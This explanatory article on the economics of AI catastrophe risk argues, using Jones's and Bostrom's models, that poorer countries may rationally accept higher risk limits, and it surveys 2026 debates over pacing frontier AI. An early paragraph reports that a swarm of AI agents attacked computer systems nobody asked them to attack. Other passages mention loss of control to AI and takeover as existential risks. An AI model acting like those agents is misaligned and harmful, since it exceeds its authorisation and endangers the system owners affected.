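# Why poorer countries may rationally accept more AI catastrophe risk than rich ones

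## What does it mean for a country to accept a risk of AI catastrophe?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may make economies grow far faster, but it may also cause a catastrophe. Economists can treat going ahead with it as a gamble and ask what chance of catastrophe would be too high to justify the growth. In standard models, people who consume less should accept a larger chance of catastrophe for the same growth. If governments act in their populations' interests, a rich country and a poor one could therefore disagree about slowing AI down even if they agree on all the facts about it.

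A similar disagreement became public in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded endorsements that same day from Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The phrase "pacing the frontier" came from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on the tools a slowdown would need. Pacing means slowing the development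 of the most capable AI, without halting training, so that safety work can catch up.

Eleven days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took the calls for pacing seriously but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026) reports his warning alongside other statements from the same week. Nigeria's vice president told the General Assembly that the country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia", and the prime minister of Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access.

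These speakers were talking about access and who sets the rules, and we can only infer from their words how much risk they think is worth taking. Countries' positions that week also did not divide neatly by income. Donald Trump told the same Assembly that the United States would encourage AI and "not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), while Finland and Norway, both rich, launched an appeal for control of the most advanced models.

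### Catastrophe, extinction and timing

An AI catastrophe is a disaster caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity or, in the case of extinction, everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using "existential risk" to cover both extinction and futures where people survive but are permanently stuck in a drastically worse state. A permanent loss of control to AI systems could be existential in that sense without killing anyone, and a model that counts only deaths would leave it out.

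Much of the economic argument starts from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), whose calculations concern extinction. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each individual faces the same 10 per cent chance of dying. By that reasoning, someone who would accept a 5 per cent chance of extinction should also accept a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity. Jones concedes that many people do not see the two kinds of risk as symmetric, and that their instinct could justify more caution about extinction. The reasoning also omits what the survivors of a partial catastrophe would lose. Applying a figure worked out for extinction to lesser disasters therefore requires further assumptions.

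Timing also matters. A yearly risk of 1 per cent adds up to about a one in three chance of catastrophe over forty years. A one-time risk of 5 per cent, taken when the world adopts the technology, equals a yearly risk of only about 0.13 per cent over the same forty years, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its period. Growiec and Prettner also distinguish extinction straight after an AI takeover from extinction at some later date, for instance once a misaligned system has gained a new capability. A later disaster would leave people some years of faster growth first, and anyone who gives less weight to the distant future will find it less bad at the same probability.

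The risk limit, written δ*, is the highest one-time probability of catastrophe at which going ahead with AI is still better, in expectation, than not doing so.

### Own risk and shared risk

Most of what economists know about how much money people want in return for accepting danger comes from risks that people take for themselves. A miner who accepts a more dangerous shaft for higher pay is the one who dies if the roof falls in. A country can similarly take a risk that falls on its own people, for example by building a cheap dam on a river that never crosses a border.

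AI catastrophe is a shared risk. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the dangers of the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports Dar's argument that because the risks "would be borne by all", a handful of companies or governments could not be left to decide how to manage them.

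A country that goes ahead thus exposes people elsewhere who had no say and may gain nothing, and refusing does not end a country's own exposure while others go ahead. Most governments cannot decide whether anyone builds the technology. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN panel, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that only a small number of AI companies and the governments of the countries where they are based have their hands on "the brakes". Pakistan or Nigeria can still support or oppose a treaty, apply its rules strictly or loosely, and decide what to sell. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo explicitly linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. In practice, a country accepts a risk when it prefers a policy with a higher chance of catastrophe to an available policy with a lower one because of the riskier policy's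 other benefits.

Countries also usually have options besides accepting or rejecting AI, such as delaying it. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and Jones allows that waiting may be best while the risk can still be reduced. Even a country with a high risk limit would prefer less risk, so it might favour a short delay if that removed enough of it.

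### Weighing income against a chance of death

Economists usually analyze such choices using expected utility. They represent how well a life goes by a number, called its utility. For each option, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The best option is the one with the highest total.

Each extra dollar of consumption adds less well-being, or utility, than the last. Another $1,000 does more for someone living on $2,000 a year than for someone living on $40,000. The utility gained from a little more consumption is called marginal utility, and utility curvature, written γ, measures how fast it falls as consumption rises. When γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling consumption halves marginal utility, and every doubling adds the same amount of utility. When γ = 2, doubling consumption cuts marginal utility to a quarter, and total utility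 has an upper limit.

To weigh income against death, economists also need a value for being alive. They usually start with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they spend $10 million in total and prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. Jones uses roughly this figure for the United States. Spread over the forty years a 40-year-old might have left, it comes to $250,000 a year. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This ratio is the value of a year of life, v.

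Because v is measured in units of a person's own consumption, a low v does not mean that the person's life has less moral worth or that they want to live any less. How v changes with income depends on the income elasticity of VSL, which is the percentage rise in VSL when income rises by one per cent. If the elasticity equals one, a country ten times as rich has a VSL ten times as high, and v is the same in both countries. Richer people value a year of life more highly relative to their consumption only if the elasticity is above one.

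For example, suppose someone who consumes $40,000 a year is offered double that for life in exchange for a one-time chance of immediate death. With γ = 1, Jones's value of life for Americans, and a utility of zero for death, being alive on $40,000 is worth 6 units, and doubling consumption adds 0.69. Refusing gives 6 units for certain, while accepting gives 6.69 units multiplied by the chance of survival. The two are equal when the chance of death is about 10 per cent, which is this person's risk limit.

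For someone who consumes $2,000 a year but is otherwise the same, the risk limit on this offer rises to about 19 per cent. Being alive at that level is worth only 3 units on the same scale, and the doubling still adds 0.69. The limit is higher because the poorer person gains as much well-being as the richer one, from one-twentieth of the money, and has less well-being to lose.

The curvature of utility matters most when the possible gain is large. If the person on $40,000 were offered a tenfold rise in consumption, the risk limit would be about 28 per cent with γ = 1 but only 13 per cent with γ = 2. With γ = 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of no more than about 14 per cent, because the person's utility is already near its ceiling.

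A country also differs from the person in the example because it would probably have grown without advanced AI. That baseline growth has to be subtracted from the prize, because the country doesn't need to gamble to get it.

### What "rational" means

In this argument, a choice is rational if it is consistent with the chooser's own interests and beliefs. A rational choice can still be unwise. For example, with γ = 1, Jones's model implies that any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in return for infinite consumption. This result follows from the model's assumptions, but Jones calls it unappealing and notes that many economists prefer higher values of γ.

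A choice can be rational without being fair, because a government could serve its own people by supporting a gamble whose losses fall mostly on foreigners.

A rational government can also have mistaken beliefs. If it puts the chance of catastrophe near zero, it will want to go ahead whatever its income. Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax", according to a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). People who disagree with that view are disagreeing about facts. The claim about rich and poor countries is more interesting because it would hold even if their governments agreed on the facts.

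### The premises

Here "poorer countries" means those that the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income. The thesis that they may rationally accept more risk rests on a chain of four premises, and it fails if any one of them does:

1. People in poorer countries have less at stake, as the models measure it, or more to gain from the same growth.
2. The gains from advanced AI would reach those people.
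3. Their governments act on the preferences that result.
4. The difference between countries is large enough to affect an international agreement.

Jones briefly remarks that people in the poorest countries, like people on low incomes in the United States, would be more willing to gamble with their lives to reach much higher living standards. This is the idea behind the first premise. But Jones's calculations, like those of Growiec and Prettner, are for a single planner who acts for everyone. Growiec and Prettner find that, with realistic risk aversion, such a planner would pay a great deal to prevent extinction and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if some risk of extinction remained. Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner try to find the most risk a poor country would accept if it decided for itself.

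The gains are uncertain. The same Reuters story reports a World Bank view that AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, and an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise Sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 per cent over ten years. Jones's examples assume growth of 10 per cent a year, which would more than double consumption over the same period. A separate World Bank article, *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, suggests that developing economies can gain most by adapting cheap, task-specific AI to local needs instead of building the most advanced models. If so, they might lose little from a slowdown confined to the most advanced models.

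Governments also have motives that a utility function for the average citizen leaves out. Pakistan's position on pacing, for example, may partly reflect its founding membership in a China-led organisation for AI cooperation. The American position is hard to explain by income, since this theory implies that a country as rich as the United States should be unusually cautious.

Different risk limits make agreement harder only when the risk lies between them. Suppose, for illustration, that a rich country's limit is 10 per cent and a poor country's is 19. If both believe the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, both want to go ahead, and if both believe it is 30 per cent, both want to stop. If both believe it is between 10 and 19 per cent, only the poor country wants to go ahead. Negotiators might then offer the poorer country a side payment of money, technology or access in return for joining.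 They might also write differentiated obligations into the treaty, meaning duties that are lighter for poorer countries, start later, or come with funding from others. Bangladesh's request for technology transfer and affordable access would fit easily into such a bargain.

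## Why would income change how much risk is worth taking?

Jones derives a rule for when a society should stop using a technology that makes it richer but might kill everyone. The rule depends on how much people value a year of life relative to their consumption. In standard models this relative value rises with income, which is a reason to expect poorer people to accept more risk.

### A rule for when to stop

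In Jones's simple model, consumption grows at a rate g for as long as AI runs, and each year of running it carries a probability δ that everyone dies. If people start with consumption c₀ and run AI for T years, their consumption reaches c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors keep the new level of consumption forever. A planner acting for everyone then chooses T to maximise expected utility:

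e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The number of people and the planner's discount rate multiply this whole expression, so they do not affect the choice.

Running AI a little longer puts everyone's utility, u(c), at risk with probability δ. It also adds g × c to consumption, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c), the marginal utility, to well-being. The planner should continue as long as δ × u(c) is no greater than g × u′(c) × c. Dividing both sides by u′(c) × c gives the rule:

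δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The term v(c) is the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, and it is about 6 for Americans. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction is therefore as bad for an American as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent growth that Jones assumes AI would bring. A 2 per cent yearly chance is as bad as losing 12 per cent, so a planner for Americans would never switch AI on.

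How v changes with consumption depends on the curvature of utility, γ. Jones uses a utility function that is standard in macroeconomics and adds a constant, ū, which determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. Death has a utility of zero. The value of a year of life is then:

- ū + log c, if γ = 1
- ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), if γ is above 1

If we set current American consumption to 1, a v of 6 requires a ū of 6 when γ = 1, 7 when γ = 2 and 6.5 when γ = 3. In all three cases v rises as people get richer, very slowly when γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), linearly when γ = 2, and with the square of consumption when γ = 3.

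Because v rises with consumption, a planner who switches AI on will eventually want to switch it off, when v(c) equals g/δ. If growth (g) is 10 per cent and the yearly risk (δ) is 1 per cent, that happens when v reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility, consumption must first rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and exposes humanity to a total risk of about one in three. When γ = 2, consumption must rise by 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4 per cent. When γ = 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, with a total risk of 2 per cent.

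These totals are the risks of running AI for the best length of time, and they differ slightly from the risk limit, δ*. Under logarithmic utility, an American offered a 55-fold rise in consumption as a single gamble should accept a risk of up to 40 per cent.

Jones says the yearly risks are made up for illustration, and the results also depend heavily on the American value of life. His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), uses a newer figure for American consumption, $56,000 a year, and values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. Spread over forty years, that makes v about 4.5. With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the planner would then run AI for about five years, at a total risk of nearly 10 per cent, instead of ruling it out.

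The simple model also has growth only while AI is running. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), a summary and extension of Jones's work for non-economists, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. In a nearly logarithmic case, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. A poorer country that was already growing quickly would have more baseline growth to subtract.

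The planner stops AI at the same level of consumption wherever people start, so someone poorer has further to go and accepts more risk on the way. A yearly risk of 2 per cent rules AI out for an American with a v of 6. Under the same logarithmic utility function, someone who consumes $2,000 a year has a v of only 3. Facing the same growth and yearly risk, that person should want AI to run until v reaches 5, at a consumption of nearly $15,000 a year. That would take 20 years and carry a total risk of about one in three.

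### Less to lose or more to gain

Jones says the poorest countries are more willing to gamble because the marginal utility of consumption is high there. He gave the same explanation in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research: "an extra thousand dollars is really valuable when you're poor". That holds for equal dollar gains, but AI in Jones's model gives everyone the same percentage growth, which amounts to far more dollars for a rich person than for a poor one.

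Income can affect v through either the numerator or the denominator of u(c) / (u′(c) × c). The numerator, u(c), is the utility a person would lose by dying. The denominator, u′(c) × c, is how much utility a given percentage rise in consumption would add.

Under logarithmic utility, marginal utility times consumption equals 1 at every income, so a poorer person's higher marginal utility does not make the same percentage growth worth more to them. They accept more risk only because in the model they have less utility to lose.

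Marginal utility matters when everyone gains the same number of dollars, as they would from an equal worldwide dividend of AI profits. With γ = 1, an extra $1,000 a year would justify a risk of death of about 0.4 per cent for someone on $40,000 and about 12 per cent for someone on $2,000.

Income also matters for equal percentage gains if γ is above 1. If someone on $40,000 and someone on $20,000 could each double their consumption, their risk limits would be about 10 and 12 per cent respectively with γ = 1, but about 8 and 17 per cent with γ = 2. When γ = 2, the doubling adds twice as much utility for the poorer person, who also has less to lose.

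The idea that poorer people have less to lose depends on the strong assumption that ū is the same for everyone. Jones chooses ū to match how Americans value their lives. Someone in Malawi might get more out of being alive than their consumption suggests, because of family, friendship or faith, and a higher ū would offset some or all of the effect of low consumption. Under logarithmic utility and equal percentage growth, the entire difference in acceptable risk between rich and poor depends on this assumption.

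With more curvature, the American ū gives absurd results for poor people. When γ = 2, utility falls to zero at one-seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. When γ = 3, it does so at about $11,000. Below those levels, the formula implies that people would be better off dead and should take any gamble. Many people in poorer countries live on less than these amounts and want to go on living. The threshold is too high to ignore when comparing countries, though Jones dismissed the problem in earlier work on economic growth because the threshold is very low for plausible parameters.

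Both difficulties make it important to measure how people in poorer countries value their lives. The model's formulas imply that the income elasticity of VSL equals γ + 1/v, which economists can test. At the American v of 6, a 1 per cent rise in income should raise VSL by about 1.2 per cent if γ = 1 and by about 2.2 per cent if γ = 2. If the true elasticity between countries were exactly 1, Jones's rule would give the same answer for a rich country and a poor one.

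### A one-time risk and longer lives

Jones's other model treats AI as a single decision. Adopting it brings a one-time risk that everyone dies immediately, and survivors enjoy faster growth and perhaps longer lives. Consumption would have grown by 2 per cent a year anyway. The risk limit is

δ* = 1 − (expected utility without AI) / (expected utility with AI, if humanity survives)

Jones again uses the American v of 6. He assumes that 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and that the planner discounts the future by another 1 per cent a year. In his scenarios, AI either raises growth to 10 per cent or produces a "singularity", which here means unlimited consumption immediately. It also either leaves mortality unchanged or halves it, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

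| Utility curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ = 2, growth alone justifies little risk because utility in any year cannot exceed 7. Enjoying that maximum forever would give a discounted total of 7 divided by 0.02, or 350. Ordinary growth already gives 325. Growth of 10 per cent raises the total to about 342, and unlimited consumption would add only another 8. No amount of wealth would therefore justify more than a 7 per cent risk of losing everything. The limit on a comparable offer was 14 per cent with no growth otherwise expected, so baseline growth of 2 per cent halves it.

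This ceiling does not limit the value of longer lives. Halving mortality raises a person's expected discounted years of life from 50 to about 67. A 25 per cent chance of losing all 67 leaves 50 on average, so halving mortality would justify that risk even if consumption did not change. Jones describes mortality and existential risk as "in the same units" because both determine how long people live.

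Longer lives would also bring the risk limits of rich and poor closer together. In this model with γ = 2, faster growth alone gives someone on $20,000 a year a limit of 10 per cent and someone on $40,000 a limit of 5 per cent. If AI also halves mortality for both, the limits become 33 and 29 per cent. The gap would be wider if the poorer person started with higher mortality and AI cut it by the same proportion. If that person's mortality started at 1.5 per cent instead of 1, the longer life alone would justify a risk of 30 per cent.

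The results change again when Jones lowers the discount rate, which makes the planner care more about future generations. With unlimited consumption and γ = 2, the risk limit falls from 7 to 3 per cent if AI does not affect mortality, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves mortality, because future generations would also live longer. Part of that rise comes from holding the birth rate fixed, which makes the population grow faster forever. But Jones shows that the argument works without this assumption. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, a planner who adds up everyone's well-being should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

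### Safety as a luxury good

Economists already had reasons to think people spend a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) asked why health care's share of American spending rose from 5.2 per cent in 1950 to 15.4 per cent in 2000. In their model, people divide their income between consumption and health care that extends their lives. Someone who owns two cars gains little from a third, but an extra year of life gives them a full year of enjoyment. Health spending should therefore grow faster than income, and they project that the best share for the United States would probably exceed 30 per cent by the middle of this century.

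*Life and Growth* (Jones 2013) applies the idea to dangerous technology. In its "Russian roulette" model, each generation decides whether to do research that usually makes people richer but has a small chance of killing them. As before, whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on v(c). If γ is below 1 and ū is zero, v stays constant, and a society that finds the gamble worthwhile once will take it forever. If γ is 1 or more, v rises with consumption, so poor generations do research until eventually one is rich enough to stop.

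A society can also spend money on making technology safer as it grows. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who can give up consumption to lower the yearly chance of catastrophe. New technology makes the world more dangerous unless the planner acts. At first, people are poor and extra consumption is valuable, so the planner gives up nothing and risk rises. Later, when people are richer, the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption and risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

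If γ is above 1, the yearly risk falls fast enough that humanity has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain eventually, even with the best policy. In the paper's illustration, with γ = 1.5, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 per cent. Faster growth usually makes long-run survival more likely in this model, because people become rich enough to pay for safety sooner.

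If this is right, today's poorer countries should become more cautious as they grow, and some of their disagreement with rich countries would be temporary. But these models describe one economy getting richer over time, and a poor country today differs in several ways from a rich country when it was poor.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a society is poor because its technology is primitive, so it also faces little danger. Malawi is poor but faces whatever dangers the world's most advanced laboratories create. The model's planner also controls the risk directly, while the government of a poor country has little influence on it.

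Poor countries also have a safer way to grow, which is to adopt technology that already exists elsewhere. In the Russian roulette model, by contrast, a generation that gives up research gives up growth. Jones notes that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries, so such a country could make nearly all of the 55-fold gain in his logarithmic example by catching up with the United States as it is now. Its government would therefore need to judge how much sooner advanced AI would get it there.

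People's preferences may also differ from those of earlier generations with the same income. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) use changes in the value of a statistical life to estimate that Americans' lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. The usual calculation, with a fixed utility function, gives about a doubling. The estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate. If the correct rate is 4 percentage points higher than the one they use, utility has fallen by more than half. But if the larger figure is roughly right, and new goods and medicines explain much of it, then income is a poor guide to how good life is in different periods. A person in a poorer country today may have a mobile phone and vaccines that no American had in 1940, and so could have more to lose than an American of the past with the same income.

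### Who can afford to wait?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about poor people with a different argument. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and measures those interests mainly in years of life. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligent AI could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below about 97 per cent.

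This figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the cut-off would be 33 per cent. The calculation also values every year equally, so it implies that people should accept up to a 50 per cent chance of immediate death in return for doubling the years they have left. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take that bet, and some of his later calculations account for risk aversion.

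Most of the paper is about how long to delay AI. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people continue to die in the meantime. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In a more detailed version, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop it quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

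Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier AI launch than others. The old and the sick are more likely to die while they wait, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain. For example, in the case where success adds 20 years of life, someone whose quality of life would also double could accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 67 per cent, or up to 83 per cent if it would quadruple. Bostrom adds that if policy gives priority to the worst off, the best launch date for the world as a whole is also earlier.

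Bostrom argues that people in poorer countries have less time to wait for AI, because their shorter lives outweigh the extra time they gain from being younger on average. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is much smaller when he compares the average years left to people now alive, but people in poor countries still have fewer.

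That difference has almost no effect on whether to launch. With 30 years left instead of 40, the cut-off rises only from 97 to 98 per cent, because both are small compared with 1,400 years. The difference matters more for how long to wait. Someone with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in a given year, and someone with 30 years left has about a 3.3 per cent chance. When the launch is already fairly safe, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by roughly that much. A year of safety research that cut the risk by 3 percentage points would be worth waiting for in the longer-lived country but not in the shorter-lived one.

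Bostrom does not claim that poor people want AI sooner. They may have different beliefs about the danger, or care about grandchildren who could safely wait. He also leaves aside the possibility that citizens of the country that leads AI development would benefit more than others. If new treatments took decades to reach poorer countries, many of the people with the most reason to hurry would die before receiving them.

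## How far apart would the limits of rich and poor countries be?

Jones's model of a one-time risk gives a risk limit for people with American consumption and an American value of life. Below, we apply the model to two hypothetical countries, one rich and one poor, to estimate roughly how far apart their limits might be. Jones does not make this comparison.

### Two countries that differ only in income

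In the rich country, each person consumes $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption (v = 6). In the poor country, each person consumes $2,000 a year. People in both countries have the same logarithmic utility function, which makes v about 3 in the poor country. Consumption in both would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI and by 10 per cent with it. As in Jones's model, mortality and discounting are each 1 per cent a year, so their combined rate, r, is 2 per cent.

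With logarithmic utility, expected lifetime utility is v/r + g/r², where g is the growth rate. The term v/r is the value of living at today's level of consumption, and g/r² is the value that growth adds.

In the rich country, living at today's consumption is worth 6/0.02, or 300 units. Without AI, growth of 2 per cent adds 50 units, for a total of 350. With AI, growth of 10 per cent adds 250, for a total of 550. The planner should accept a risk of up to 200/550, or about 36 per cent, which is close to the 35 per cent that Jones finds for nearly logarithmic utility.

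In the poor country, living at today's consumption is worth only 150 units. The total is 200 without AI and 400 with it, so the risk limit is 50 per cent. AI adds the same 200 units in both countries, but people in the poor country have less to lose. In general:

δ* = (g_A − g₀) / (g_A + r × v)

Here g_A is growth with AI and g₀ is baseline growth.

A twentyfold difference in consumption thus moves the limit by 14 percentage points. The effect is modest because v depends on the logarithm of consumption. A country consuming $10,000 a head would have a limit of 42 per cent, and one consuming $500 a head would have a limit of 60 per cent. Jones also cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's argument that v should not fall below 1, since people would give up at least their consumption to be alive to consume. With v = 1 the limit is 67 per cent, so on these assumptions no country, however poor, would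 accept a higher risk.

The size of the gap depends on some of the shared assumptions. Growth of 10 per cent a year forever is hard to believe. If it lasted 40 years and then fell back to 2 per cent, the limits would be 24 and 35 per cent. The gap also depends on the American value of life. Jones's later figures, which imply a v of about 4.5 at a consumption of $56,000, would give limits of 42 and 65 per cent.

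### Growth without AI

Suppose that without advanced AI, the poor country's consumption would grow by 6 per cent a year for 40 years as it caught up with existing technology, and by 2 per cent a year after that. Baseline growth is then worth 105 units instead of 50. The total is 255 without AI and still 400 with it, so the gain from the gamble is only 145, and the risk limit falls to 36 per cent, the same as in the rich country.

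This would happen even if the poor country did not catch up. After 40 years of 6 per cent growth, its people would consume about $22,000 each, compared with about $89,000 in the rich country. The prospect of rapid growth is enough to make the planner cautious from the start. If the rapid growth were to last only 20 years, the limit would be 42 per cent.

Some poor regions are growing at about this rate. Xinhua's *World Bank lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 2.5 pct* (2026) reports forecast growth of 6.3 per cent for South Asia and 2.2 per cent for the United States. These figures are for whole economies, and South Asia's growth per person is lower because its population is rising. Population growth makes a bigger difference in the poorest countries. The World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* forecasts that low-income economies will grow by 5.4 per cent in 2026, but that their output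 per person will rise by only about 2.7 per cent a year from 2026 to 2028. If the poor country in the example grew at 2.7 per cent forever, its risk limit would be 46 per cent.

Forty years of 6 per cent growth would be exceptional. The World Bank (2026) projects that by 2028, developing economies other than China and India will together have gone nearly a decade without narrowing the gap in income per person with advanced economies. A poor country that expected no growth without AI would have a limit of 62 per cent. On this model, two poor countries with the same income could therefore have limits of 36 and 62 per cent because one is growing fast and the other is not growing. That gap is nearly twice the one between the rich and poor countries in the original comparison.

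Baseline growth also depends on the policy. An agreement that slowed only the most capable AI would leave countries free to use existing systems, so any growth those systems bring belongs in the baseline. A complete ban would remove that growth and make the gamble look better by comparison.

### A smaller or later gain from AI

The example so far assumes that AI would make both countries grow equally fast. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports a World Bank warning that AI could instead widen the gap between rich and poor countries if developing economies lack what they need to benefit from it.

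If AI raised growth to 10 per cent in the rich country but only 4 per cent in the poor one, growth with AI would be worth 100 units to the poor country instead of 250. AI would raise the poor country's total from 200 to 250, so it should accept a risk of no more than 20 per cent. It would be much more cautious than the rich country despite having a twentieth of the income. Its limit would match the rich country's only if AI raised its growth to about 6.6 per cent.

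Delay has a similar effect. If AI brought the poor country 10 per cent growth, but only after 20 years, its limit would be 40 per cent. With a delay of 28 years, its limit would be the same as the rich country's. The model assumes that a catastrophe would happen immediately and kill people in both countries, so a country that has to wait for the benefits still takes on the whole risk at the start.

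### A different value of life

The poor country's v of 3 depends on the assumption that ū is the same in both countries. If people in the poor country also valued a year of life at six years of their own consumption, both limits would be 36 per cent.

If v falls from 6 to 3 across a twentyfold difference in income, the average income elasticity of VSL is about 1.23. If the true elasticity were 1.5, v in the poor country would be 1.3 and its limit 63 per cent. If it were 0.8, v would be nearly 11 and the limit 25 per cent, so the poor country should take less risk than the rich one. Small differences in measured elasticities can reverse the result.

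Jones's own work shows how much depends on using one utility function everywhere. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) compared welfare across countries by asking what share of American consumption would make someone indifferent between living in the United States and living elsewhere. They used logarithmic utility and set ū so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American was worth $6 million. In *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"*, Jones and Klenow (2016) report that a 40-year-old's remaining life is worth about 170 years of consumption in the United States, 53 in India and 13 in Malawi. The figures for India and Malawi are predicted from the American calibration, not from asking or observing people there.

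Life expectancy in Jones and Klenow's data was 50 years in Malawi and 61 in South Africa. Yet short lives reduce measured welfare less in Malawi (about 32 per cent) than in South Africa (about 43 per cent), because the model counts each lost year in Malawi as a small loss. Jones and Klenow say that the weak effect of early death in very poor countries "seems extreme". When they value the lost years at the American level of utility instead, American welfare rises from about 100 times Malawi's to about 800 times. The assumption that makes early death count as a small loss in Malawi also raises the poor country's risk limit in our example.

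A value of life estimated from individual risks may also be a poor guide to valuing extinction risk. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a comment on Jones's later paper, compares that value with US spending on deflecting asteroids. The spending implies a value of about $0.75 million for each American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses.

This need not mean that people care little about extinction. Chevalier suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the spending to others. In a 2023 survey, only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. If people thought extinction was twice as bad as the sum of individual deaths, v would in effect double in both countries and the limits would fall to 24 and 36 per cent. If v were a tenth of the usual figure in both, which is below Rosen's lower bound,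 the limits would be 71 and 75 per cent, so income would make little difference.

### Longer lives

Next, suppose that 1.5 per cent of people in the poor country die each year, compared with 1 per cent in the rich one. If AI had no effect on mortality, this would lower the poor country's limit from 50 to 46 per cent, because growth takes time and people who die sooner enjoy less of it.

If AI also cuts mortality to 0.5 per cent a year in both countries, the limits are much higher, at about 59 per cent in the rich country and 76 per cent in the poor one. People in both countries live longer and spend more of their lives with high consumption, but life expectancy triples in the poor country and only doubles in the rich one.

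Some of that improvement might happen without advanced AI, as it has in richer countries. If existing medicine alone would immediately cut the poor country's mortality to 1 per cent, the country's limit would be 69 per cent instead of 76. As with growth, the planner should count only the gains that the country could not get more safely.

Impatience works like higher mortality. If people in the poor country discounted the future by 3 per cent a year instead of 1, r would double to 4 per cent. The product r × v would then be the same in both countries, and so would their limits.

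### Where the American calibration breaks down

These limits are high because utility is logarithmic. With γ = 2, the rich country's limit falls to 4.9 per cent, but the same calculation gives a meaningless result for the poor country.

Utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a fraction of the American level. People in the poor country consume one-twentieth as much as Americans, so their utility is 7 − 20, or −13. Death has a utility of zero, and life has a higher utility only when consumption exceeds about $5,700 a year.

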